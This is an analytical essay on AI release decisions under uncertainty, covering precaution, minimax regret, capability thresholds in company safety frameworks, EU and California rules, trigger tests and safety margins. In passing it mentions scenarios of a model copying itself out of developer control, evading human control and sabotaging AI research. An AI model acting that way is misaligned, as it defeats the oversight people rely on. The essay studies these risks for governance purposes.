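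*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003), a well-known attack on precaution, also concerns harms left off the list. Sunstein considers a strong form of the principle, which puts the burden of proof on whoever creates a potential risk and demands regulation even without evidence that significant harm is likely. Applied consistently, it forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each creates some risk. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because losses trouble them more than missed gains, vivid dangers come to mind more easily, and the side effects of regulation are hard to see. For example, someone who imagines a terrorist using a released AI model may overlook an attack that the model would have stopped if it had not been withheld.

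This objection defeats a rule against taking any risk. Maximin and minimax regret avoid it because they compare the options and always permit at least one. The EU's precautionary principle avoids it differently, by requiring officials to consider the consequences of both acting and not acting. But maximin and minimax regret can still go wrong if the people applying them list the dangers of releasing a model and omit those of withholding it.

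Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, supports strong precautions against catastrophes on three grounds: people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, politicians may delay when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and sometimes nobody knows the probabilities. Only the last is a reason to abandon expected value, since the other two are reasons to apply it properly. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation but allows four exceptions, including cases where the worst outcome is so bad, and likely enough, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also favor eliminating it.

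The 2024 article extends the argument to AI. It builds on the philosopher John Rawls's view that maximin makes most sense when the probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees, and the other options could end in something unacceptable. Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. One ends in either $100 or being shot, and the other in either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Most people who didn't know the odds would presumably take the second.

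The condition about gains is the hardest to meet in practice. If avoiding a catastrophe means giving up almost nothing, everyone will agree to do it and the rule adds little. But in Sunstein's view, eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

Economists have raised two other objections. The first is that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. Sunstein answers that this assumes the probabilities are known, though the objection has some force if people know that the probability is low but not its exact value. The second, from Milton Friedman and others, is that probabilities are never unknown, because people's choices reveal the ones they act on. But a choice can reveal a belief without showing that the belief has any basis. Sunstein replies that two Labradors reveal probabilities in the same sense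 when they react to cars and strange noises.

Sunstein concludes that a regulator should compare two amounts, how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives and how much maximin would give up. Rough magnitudes are enough for both. In the example, withholding the model is a poor bargain when described as giving up at least $740 million to improve the worst expected cost by $250 million. It looks far better when described as paying $750 million to rule out a $100 billion loss. People who think the experts' estimates carry some information should prefer the first description, while those who think the estimates are worthless have more reason to prefer the second.

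No one could use maximin for every danger. Sunstein imagines a society that spends all its money eliminating catastrophic hazards of unknown probability and has none left for hazards that are terrible but not catastrophic, some of them 90% likely. He still calls strong protective measures reasonable when a catastrophe is possible, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, even if this leads to too many precautions.

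### Testing a policy against many futures

A short list of scenarios can easily miss the one that matters. Robust decision making, a method developed at the research organization RAND, uses computers to examine hundreds or thousands of scenarios. Lempert (2025), one of its developers, writes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* that the method aims to improve decisions rather than predictions.

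The people involved first agree on their goals, the available policies, the main uncertainties and a model that connects them. Analysts then test each policy in many plausible futures and look for conditions that make it fail. They revise the policy to cope with those conditions and test it again. The resulting policy should do well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

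An early application compared carbon taxes and subsidies for clean technology. The model had 30 uncertain inputs. The analysts selected 1,611 futures that all reproduced the economic history of 1950 to 2000 but differed by up to a factor of ten in emissions by the middle of this century. Combining taxes and subsidies did well in a wide range of these futures and was also the minimax-regret choice.

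The developer in the example can do a small version of this by hand. Take the policy of releasing the model with strong safeguards. Let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without them and *s* the share of the risk they remove. In millions of dollars, this policy costs more than withholding when

50 + 100,000 × *p* × (1 − *s*) > 800

which simplifies to *p* × (1 − *s*) > 0.75%. The policy therefore fails when the risk that remains after safeguards, the residual risk, is above 0.75%. If the safeguards remove 90% of the risk, that happens when *p* is above 7.5%. If they remove only half, it happens above 1.5%. The developer now knows what to watch for, though nobody has said how likely it is.

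Now suppose the developer amends the policy so that it still releases the model with safeguards but withdraws it after five weeks, about a tenth of the year, if the evidence by then favors the pessimists. If they are right, the developer pays $50 million for safeguards, bears a tenth of the $1 billion in expected harm and loses nine-tenths of the value of a year's release, or $720 million. The total is $870 million instead of $1,050 million, and the largest regret falls from $250 million to $70 million.

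This optimistically assumes that five weeks of use would reveal who is right. A false alarm would lead to a needless withdrawal costing about $720 million. If the risk is really 1 in 100,000 but the evidence produces a false alarm more than about 28% of the time, the amended policy has a larger maximum regret than the original. Below that rate, even a fairly unreliable warning can still be useful.

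The amendment works only if the developer can reverse the release. A company that lets people download the model can't, so it still faces the full $1,050 million. Reversibility is therefore worth up to $180 million, even if a downloadable model is no riskier at first. Withholding is also reversible, since the developer can release the model later and lose only the benefits it would have brought in the meantime. But reversibility doesn't help with harm that happens quickly, and users keep what they learned from a model after it is switched off.

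### Layers and resilience

Protecting against irreversible harm requires several safeguards, so that one can fail without disaster. Suppose three safeguards each stop 70% of attackers. If they fail independently, only 2.7% of attackers get past all three. But if a tenth of attackers can disable all three at once, 12.4% get through, more than the 10% who would get past a single safeguard that reliably stops 90%.

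Safeguards within a model tend to share weaknesses. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* notes that people can cheaply remove some developers' safeguards, especially from models they can download, and can trick other models into misbehaving or steal them. Someone with a stolen copy avoids the developer's filter, monitoring and access limits all at once. It therefore makes sense to put some safeguards elsewhere, for example by controlling dangerous biological materials, repairing software and detecting outbreaks early.

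These outside layers are central to the case for societal resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit the harm when something goes wrong. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad portfolio of defenses, in which alignment (making models behave as intended) is only one part. They call resilience "the most neglected component today" and argue that it must become central. If capable models do remain widely available, withholding one achieves little, but a defense against pathogens works regardless of whose model helped design them. That defense also protects against natural outbreaks, so it is useful even if they are wrong about availability.

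Narayanan and Kapoor call many such measures "no regret" policies, which is too strong, at least in the sense used above. A warning system costs money, and people would somewhat regret paying for it if it never detected anything. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that defenses against existing bioterrorism will work against terrorists who use AI. But if AI leads to ten times as many attempts, a defense that stops 99% of them will let through ten times as many as before, so the right amount of resilience still depends on the size of the risk.

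Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's proposals depend even more on how AI develops. For instance, promoting competition through open releases would help if AI develops like earlier technologies, but might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They acknowledge this and recommend pursuing such measures cautiously while preparing to change course. That is sensible for most of these measures, but governments can't withdraw a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

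Resilience gets more attention now than it did when *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued for it and noted that many approaches to AI risk concentrated on the models' capabilities. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) gives societal resilience its own chapter, alongside chapters on risk assessment, system development and control. Woollaston's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what the foundation calls societal resilience.

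Spending money does not guarantee readiness, though. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is spreading through critical infrastructure in the United States faster than anyone can guard against the risks. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to assess how vulnerable and resilient a country is, partly because tests of a model's capabilities are limited predictors of actual risk.

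*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) identifies a similar weakness in AI companies' frontier safety frameworks, the policies that explain how a developer will assess and respond to severe risks from its most capable models. Mengesha finds that these policies define clear internal triggers for stronger safeguards but concentrate on preventing harm. They include little about how companies, governments and infrastructure operators would respond together if prevention failed, which Mengesha calls the "coordination gap". For example, the policies do not cover a model that copies itself out of a company's control but then fails to improve itself, so that nobody is sure how dangerous it is.

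Mengesha argues that an extra dollar may now do more good if spent on response, but doesn't call for less prevention, which still comes out ahead in expected-value calculations for existential risk. Companies have little reason to spend that dollar, because they would bear the cost while others got most of the benefit, and because vague plans leave them more room to bargain with regulators. Governments may have stronger motives. RAND suggests that the ability to manage AI risks could become critical to national success, since accidents and misuse reduce what a country gains from the technology.

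Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, in which a public authority would keep a library of possible crises. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies with good plans might get access to public computing power, and companies that failed to act when their plans called for it could forfeit a bond.

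The idea suits deep uncertainty because people can say what they would do in a crisis without agreeing on how likely it is. But it is only a proposal, and Mengesha does not test any company's policy against simulated futures to see where it fails. Mengesha also admits that the library could omit the crisis that matters, that having plans on file could create false confidence, and that companies might file plans they cannot or will not carry out. Regular drills would expose some of those plans, and a registry could start holding drills with only a few willing participants.

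## Capability thresholds that trigger safeguards

Mengesha's registry would have many organizations state in advance what would make them act. AI companies already do this for their own models by setting capability thresholds in their frontier safety frameworks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of a dozen companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Most of the policies contain such thresholds, and eight also give conditions for halting development.

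The main attraction of a threshold is that people can observe a model's capabilities even though they can't observe its risk. A tester can have a model attack a well-defended computer system and see whether it breaks in. No similar test would show whether the yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000, because a year without one is by far the most likely outcome in both cases.

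People who disagree about the probability might also agree on a rule. In the example of the $100 billion catastrophe, suppose the optimists expect the model to fail at dangerous tasks and the pessimists expect it to succeed. Both could accept a rule that the developer withholds the model if it succeeds. They can agree on the rule before the model is ready for release and every week of delay costs money, and outsiders can later check whether the developer followed its written rule.

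Expensive measures can also wait. In the example, withholding costs $800 million and is a waste of money on two of the three estimates, so a developer has good reason to look for a warning sign first. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, followed this logic strictly in its first framework in 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, Anthropic defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. It committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

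Whoever sets a capability threshold has to decide which abilities are dangerous enough to act on. That depends on how many people would misuse them and how much harm would follow, so using a threshold still requires estimating the risk, but at an earlier stage.

### From a threat to a threshold

Companies set thresholds by working backward from a possible disaster. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then defines a "critical capability level" as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to do so.

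One of the biology thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns a well-funded team, perhaps with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities, that wants to make a new kind of chemical or biological weapon able to do at least as much harm as Covid-19. Anthropic thinks such a team is mainly held back today by a lack of expertise. Only hundreds of specialists could do the work, and the team would have to recruit one. A model reaches the threshold if it can take that specialist's place from beginning to end.

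The next part is a test, which has to be indirect because nobody can run the real scenario. The last part is the safeguard. Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that such teams will not become significantly more likely to succeed, whether they use the model as customers or steal it. This would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on RAND's scale for protecting a model's weights, the files that contain the trained model.

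Setting a threshold mostly requires judging what the bottleneck is. If the team's main obstacle is a shortage of materials, a model with a specialist's knowledge adds less danger than the threshold implies. If analysts have overlooked an easier path to the same weapon, a model could stay below the threshold and still be dangerous. Like the scenario lists used for maximin and minimax regret, thresholds protect only against dangers that somebody thought to include.

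Testers can also underestimate a model by not trying hard enough to bring out its abilities. Anthropic (2026) records that some of its evaluations in 2024 omitted basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. The company thought these omissions were unlikely to have hidden much. Google DeepMind warns that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out dangerous abilities than its own testers do, and concludes that the tests should be conservative. It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does. There, it also considers how much its models are speeding up its own work.

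Any threshold based on uplift, meaning how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm, needs a baseline. Anthropic compares its models with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind with a world that has no generative AI. Fixing the baseline in the past matters because uplift can compound across models. If a company compared each model only with the one before, ten models in a row could raise a novice's chance of making a weapon about a thousandfold while each appeared only to double it.

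Thresholds written years ahead are guesses about models that don't exist yet, and some turn out to be wrong. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive without human help. In 2024 the company decided that this ability, at the level it had described, didn't justify those safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint that calls for more testing. A skeptic could object that a company hasn't committed itself to much if it relaxes a threshold as its models approach it. The change seems reasonable, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting a mistake or avoiding an inconvenient requirement, especially when the same company writes the threshold, runs the test and pays for the safeguards.

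### Deriving the threshold from acceptable risk

A company could set thresholds for the risk it will accept instead of for a model's capabilities. For example, it might require that a model raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by no more than a given number of percentage points. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) find risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because people ultimately care about risk, but much harder to evaluate reliably.

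They propose using both risk thresholds and capability thresholds. A company first defines how much risk is too much, uses that to help set its capability thresholds, and then relies mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to define acceptable risk, and that risk thresholds should play a more direct role if risk estimates become more reliable.

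Suppose a regulator will accept a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a model causes a catastrophe. Analysts believe that about 100 people a year would try to cause one with its help. The model may then raise each person's chance of success by about 1 in 100,000:

acceptable uplift per person = acceptable yearly risk ÷ number of attempts = 0.001 ÷ 100 = 0.00001

Experts would judge which ability gives that much uplift, and testers would check each new model for it. If the analysts later expected 1,000 attempts a year, the acceptable uplift would fall to 1 in a million, and the threshold would have to move to a weaker ability.

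A capability threshold still depends on a disputed estimate of the number of attempts, but people argue about that estimate once, openly, instead of before every release. This improves the procedure, but it doesn't help much if the parties' estimates differ by a factor of ten thousand. Each party will then derive a different threshold, and the pessimists may choose one that existing models already meet.

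The break-even probabilities make the task a little easier, because the developer only has to judge whether an ability brings the risk above or below each of them. In the example, safeguards are worth having above a risk of 1 in 1,800 and withholding is worth having above 7.5%, so the developer needs two thresholds, one for each measure. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a similar structure, in which a "High" capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and a "Critical" one could create new ways.

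Companies don't always separate capability from risk when they set thresholds. Google DeepMind's threshold for biological and similar weapons is help that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". To decide whether a model has reached it, evaluators have to estimate expected harm, which capability thresholds were meant to avoid. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

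A threshold can also omit a crucial number. AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' safety practices, objects in its commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI's High threshold for biology doesn't make clear whether a model must enable 0.01% or 100% of novices to create a threat. Those readings differ by a factor of 10,000, as much as the optimists and pessimists in the example do. People who disagree about the risk can agree on such vague wording because it doesn't settle their disagreement.

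### The thresholds now in force

Anthropic's current thresholds are in version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect in July 2026. Google DeepMind's are in version 3.1 of its framework, from April 2026. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows that it was still assessing models against them in October. OpenAI's thresholds are in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*.

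| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Novel weapons: replaces the rare specialist a well-funded team would need | High: gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people | Tracked level: gives actors with low to medium resources help that creates a material risk of significant harm. Critical level: gives the same actors help that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
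| Cyberattacks | No threshold | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws. Critical: does this against many hardened critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new attack strategies from a general goal | Critical level: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Replaces all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. Critical: fully automates the research, or cuts the time for a new generation of models to a fifth | Acceleration: has substantially sped up AI progress. Automation: does the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

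The three companies' thresholds are most alike in biology, where all of them worry about a model that lets people with modest skills or resources make a weapon. Anthropic and OpenAI have a further threshold for novel weapons. Google DeepMind instead added a lower threshold in April 2026, called the "tracked" level, for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. At that level, it applies its safeguards and rules for accepting risk proportionately.

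The companies' policies differ most on cyberattacks. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for them, so a model's ability to break into well-defended systems would not by itself trigger anything in the policy. Anthropic says the policy covers only its most central measures against the catastrophic risks it prioritizes, and that it addresses other concerns elsewhere. OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, set far apart. To reach the higher one, Critical, as worded in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model must find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". AI Lab Watch called the Critical threshold extremely high and the lower one vague, and pointed out that a model could make human hackers far more effective long before it automated their work. The objection to the height of the Critical threshold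 is somewhat weaker now, because OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its Astra model had reached it.

Anthropic and OpenAI give different numbers for their AI research thresholds. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that two years of progress happen in one. If models normally gain the equivalent of a ninefold increase in computing power in a year, a doubled pace would give an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). OpenAI's Critical threshold is a pace five times that of 2024, kept up for several months. Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold is a "substantial" speed-up, with no number given.

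Anthropic has revised this threshold twice since February 2026 and admits that it has been hard to define. The July revision covers the case where AI tools speed up research a great deal but other causes slow it down, so the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic would not treat the threshold as crossed, because the trend might well continue without accelerating. This is defensible if the danger is runaway progress, but it means AI could be doing a very large share of the company's research, with the opportunities for sabotage that brings, before the pace-based part of the threshold is met. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings should apply well before then.

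Another problem with thresholds based on pace is that nobody can measure an acceleration until it has been going on for a while, so the safeguards come late. Anthropic partly avoids this by counting expected as well as observed accelerations, and suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible for less demanding safeguards.

Companies have different requirements for models that cross a capability threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model with a High capability, and also during development if the capability is Critical. Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before it releases a model that reaches a critical level. Since rewriting its policy in February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit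 to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

Google DeepMind also explains how it weighs a safeguard's downsides when assigning it to a threshold, which the others mostly don't. It recommends only moderately strong security for models that are good at cyberattacks. The company thinks stronger security is probably not worth the harm to innovation, because although well-resourced states might want to steal such a model, automated defenses could adapt. For a model that could fully automate AI research, it recommends much stronger security despite that harm. Google DeepMind is doing the balancing step of the proportionality test in advance for a whole class of models.

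OpenAI's thresholds may not last. In August 2026 the company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach than its framework provided. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the framework dates from 2023 and that models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds. A month after that announcement, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI was still working out how to turn its new practices into a framework. Once models have passed the highest threshold, a set of thresholds is no longer useful for planning because it doesn't indicate what should happen next.

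### What the law requires

Lawmakers have taken up the companies' idea. GovAI describes the company frameworks as a foundation for both the EU's rules and California's.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires them to define "systemic risk tiers" for their most capable models. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, though companies may add other measures such as risk estimates. The model must not have reached at least one of the tiers, so a company whose model reaches the top tier has to write a new one, which is a sensible answer to the problem OpenAI ran into.

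Companies must always have tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document from its Preparedness Framework, has tiers for all four. Companies must also justify how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. They may keep developing or selling the model only if they decide that the risk is acceptable.

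California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is lighter. It applies to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, the thresholds they use to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk and how they apply safeguards based on the results of their assessments. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for much larger events, such as threats to human existence, and deals with the California definition in separate documents.

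Neither set of rules fixes the level of any threshold. A company could comply with SB 53 by publishing a very high threshold and keeping to it. The EU's rules at least require a justification, which the regulator can reject. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, a fiftieth of what the strong safeguards cost in the example. The main effect of SB 53 is probably to make companies' promises public and harder to abandon quietly, which is useful even if the promises are weak.

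### Missed dangers and false alarms

Any test of a dangerous ability can miss a dangerous model or raise a false alarm about one that is not dangerous. Whether a trigger is worth having depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

Suppose the developer in the example can buy a test for $5 million. If the pessimists are right and the risk is 1 in 10, the test raises an alarm 80% of the time. If either of the other groups is right, it raises a false alarm 10% of the time.

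The developer could use the test in two ways. It could plan to release the model with strong safeguards in any case, and withhold it if the alarm sounds. Or it could plan a standard release and add the safeguards only if the alarm sounds. When the pessimists are right, for instance, the total cost of the first plan in millions of dollars is

5 + 0.8 × 800 + 0.2 × 1,050 = 855

The table gives the totals for both plans, with equal weight on the three estimates in the last column. It also includes a more cautious version of the test, which treats doubtful results as alarms. That version misses only 5% of real dangers but raises false alarms 40% of the time.

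| Total cost, in millions of dollars | Probability 1 in 100,000 | Probability 1 in 1,000 | Probability 1 in 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong safeguards, no test | 50 | 60 | 1,050 | 387 |
| Safeguards always, withhold on alarm | 130 | 139 | 855 | 375 |
| Safeguards only on alarm | 11 | 101 | 2,845 | 986 |
| Safeguards always, withhold on cautious alarm | 355 | 361 | 818 | 511 |
| Safeguards only on cautious alarm | 26 | 89 | 1,503 | 539 |

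Using the ordinary test to decide whether to withhold the model lowers the average cost from $387 million to $375 million. Using it to decide whether to add safeguards raises the cost to $986 million, mostly because the test misses a real danger one time in five, and the developer then releases the model without safeguards.

Even with a flawless test, waiting for an alarm before adding safeguards would cost an average of $389 million, slightly more than having them all along. This is because the safeguards are worth their price on the middle estimate too, and if the optimists are right, they cost little compared with a catastrophe. Waiting makes sense only for someone who is nearly certain that the most optimistic group is right and gives the pessimists no more than about a 2% chance. Cheap measures should therefore be in place before any trigger is reached.

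The cautious test cuts the average cost of triggered safeguards from $986 million to $539 million, but raises the average cost of triggered withholding from $375 million to $511 million, which is worse than having no test. When the test triggers safeguards, a missed danger costs almost $9 billion and a false alarm at most $49 million, so the developer should accept many false alarms to avoid one miss. When it triggers withholding a model that already has safeguards, a miss costs $250 million and a false alarm about $745 million.

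Withholding is better than safeguards only if the pessimists are more than about 75% likely to be right. An ordinary alarm raises that probability from a third to 80%, which is just enough. A cautious alarm raises it only to 54%, because so many cautious alarms are false. If an ordinary test raises no alarm, the probability is still 10%, so safeguards are worth having, as they are at any probability above about half a percent.

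Under the "cannot rule out" standard, a company treats a threshold as crossed when tests fail to show that it has not been. OpenAI applied this standard to Astra in August 2026, before it had firm evidence, and Google DeepMind uses the same phrase in its tracked level for models that might evade human control. Following the standard in effect means choosing the cautious test. That is the right choice for filters, monitoring and isolated test environments, if these are as cheap relative to the harm as the safeguards in the example. A company should want stronger evidence before withholding a model, unless the possible loss is much larger than $100 billion.

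The benefit of triggered withholding is small and somewhat fragile. It disappears if the test raises false alarms more than about 12% of the time. The calculation also assumes that a developer who withholds the model saves the $50 million that safeguards would have cost. If that money is already spent when the alarm sounds, the average rises to $391 million and the developer would do slightly better without the test. Minimax regret gives a firmer result, and calculating it doesn't require choosing weights. The largest regret from triggered withholding is about $130 million whether or not the money is already spent, around half the $250 million from safeguards alone.

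People with different estimates may also agree on a trigger less readily than hoped. By the pessimists' estimates, the ordinary withholding rule saves $195 million compared with safeguards alone. Each of the other groups expects it to cost about $80 million, nearly all of it from false alarms. They might still accept it as a compromise, especially if false alarms were rarer. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the rule would cost them only about $12 million.

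### Leaving room for growth between tests

A model that is below a threshold today may cross it later, because developers keep improving models after testing them and users find ways to get more out of them. A more capable successor may also be in training already. A company therefore needs a safety margin, so that it gets a warning before a model reaches the dangerous level.

How large the margin should be depends on the pace of progress and the time between tests. In November 2026 METR reported, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, that the length of the tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are largely software work, and METR measures their length by how long they take skilled people. If a company tests every six months, the growth it has to allow for is

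2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a person 40 hours. If the company tests every six months and task length grows roughly threefold in that time, the threshold for triggering safeguards would have to be about 13 hours. If the company also needs three months to build the safeguards, it must allow for nine months of growth, a factor of 5.7, and the threshold should be about 7 hours. If progress then went twice as fast as expected, task length would grow tenfold between tests, more than the threshold allows for.

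This is only a rough guide. A model's skill in biology may not grow at the same pace as its skill in software, and a person's chance of making a weapon may not rise at the same pace as either. An ability that depends on getting every step of a long task right might appear suddenly.

Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms. A model that passed the tests was supposed to be far enough from danger that one trained with six times as much effective compute would still be safe. A year later, the company disclosed that its tests in one area had not been set up to establish such a buffer. It couldn't confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. In October 2024, it replaced the number with a requirement for informal estimates of how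 further progress would change the test results. Anthropic saw little risk in this as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but warned that numerical predictions might become necessary later.

In the same revision, Anthropic lengthened the time between full assessments from three months to six because the shorter schedule had led to rushed tests. One round had finished three days late. At METR's latest pace, the change raises the growth between assessments from 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold, so Anthropic removed its fixed margin while increasing the need for one. Better tests may have justified the longer interval in 2024, but they would have to be much better to justify it now.

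The current policy relies less on a fixed schedule. Anthropic publishes a general risk report every three to six months, and also analyzes the risks of any publicly released model it considers significantly more capable than those already covered. For models it uses only internally, it has 30 days to do this after determining that one poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Tying the analysis to the model reduces the need for a margin, but the company must first notice that the model is more capable.

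Google DeepMind keeps a margin but doesn't publish its size. It sets "alert thresholds" meant to warn when a model may reach a critical capability level before the next full assessment. If progress outpaces the margin, the company may test more often or adjust the thresholds. It may also move a threshold when a model crosses it but still seems far from the critical level. This is reasonable if the threshold was badly placed, but a developer under pressure to release could use the same rule to shrink its margin a little with each model.

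The EU's Code of Practice requires companies that sign it to include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for improvements to the model after the assessment, tests that underestimate the model's capabilities, and safeguards that fail. Each company chooses the size of its margin and has to justify it.

Like a cautious test, a wide margin triggers safeguards for many models that will never become dangerous. This is acceptable for measures like filters and monitoring, which the developer might as well have early. When the safeguard is withholding a model, it is better to keep the margin small by testing often. A company that tested every month would need to allow for only about 20% growth between tests, provided that a month is long enough to test properly.

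## How much testing is proportionate before deciding

A trigger is only as reliable as the test behind it, which suggests putting effort into measuring the risk before choosing safeguards. The three groups of experts in the example can't all be right, and a good enough test might show which are wrong. Each group can support testing, since each expects the evidence to favor its own estimate. But tests take money and time, so somebody has to decide when there has been enough testing.

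Mougan and colleagues apply the legal test of proportionality to AI evaluations. Half of the 22 authors work for the European Commission, most of them in the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) notes that their paper does not commit the AI Office.

### Suitable, necessary and balanced tests

An evaluation is suitable if it reveals enough about the risk. Mougan and colleagues suggest four criteria:

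- Realistic: it reflects real conditions, which for a cyberattack include incomplete information and human behavior.
- Sensitive: it detects meaningful changes in ability, so a test that every model passes or every model fails is of little use.
- Specific: it measures something that matters to the risk in question, such as a step in an attack.
- Rigorous: it follows the standards of measurement science.

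An evaluation, like any other measure, is necessary if nothing less burdensome would work as well. The burden includes staff, computing power, time and intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of a model. If every evaluation were plotted by its burden and effectiveness, the necessary ones would form a line called the Pareto frontier, along which more effective evaluations are always more burdensome. In practice, evaluations are hard to plot this way because one may be more realistic and another more rigorous.

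Mougan and colleagues say that a regulator deciding how much testing is proportionate should consider the latest risk estimate, the size of the company, and how far the company is responsible for its own constraints. They recommend starting with cheap tests such as multiple-choice questions, since a model that clearly fails a simplified task is unlikely to succeed at the real one. If the model does well or the result is unclear, testers move on to longer and more realistic tasks, and continue until they have enough confidence in their risk estimate.

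The EU's Code of Practice has a similar structure. Under its safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, companies run "lighter-touch" evaluations at trigger points they define, such as a stage of development or an amount of training compute. Worrying results call for a deeper assessment, and every model needs a full assessment before it goes on the market. A company can skip outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already accepted. To qualify, the model must, among other things, score no higher than the accepted one on lightweight benchmarks. The Code lets companies disregard minor increases in capability, which could add up over a series of models if each model became the reference for the next.

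### Three tests of hacking ability

Mougan and colleagues illustrate their method with the example of a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. They compare three evaluations.

*HonestCyberEval* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2024) used a copy of the Nginx web server in which the organizers of a US government contest had planted flaws. Each model got the faulty code and up to 15 attempts to trigger each flaw. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt real systems containing flaws for which companies had paid rewards, and had AI agents find, exploit and repair those flaws. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a description of a known flaw and the code that contained it, and asked for an input that would trigger the flaw.

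| | HonestCyberEval | BountyBench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 14, in one program | 40, in 25 systems | 1,507, in 188 projects |
| Reported cost of running it | About $1 to $327 per model | About $80 to $860 per agent | Over $40,000, plus 1,000 hours of advanced chips, for the whole study |
| Best result in the original study | 13 of 14 flaws triggered | 12.5% of flaws found, 67.5% exploited, 90% repaired | 22% of flaws triggered |

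Mougan and colleagues conclude that each method is on the frontier. HonestCyberEval is a cheap screen on which a model's failure is informative but its success is only a weak warning. BountyBench is more realistic but takes more work to set up; Zhang and colleagues spent up to tens of hours on each system or task they added. CyberGym gives the strongest statistical evidence and appears to cost the most. A regulator might therefore require HonestCyberEval first, then one of the others if there were signs of higher risk.

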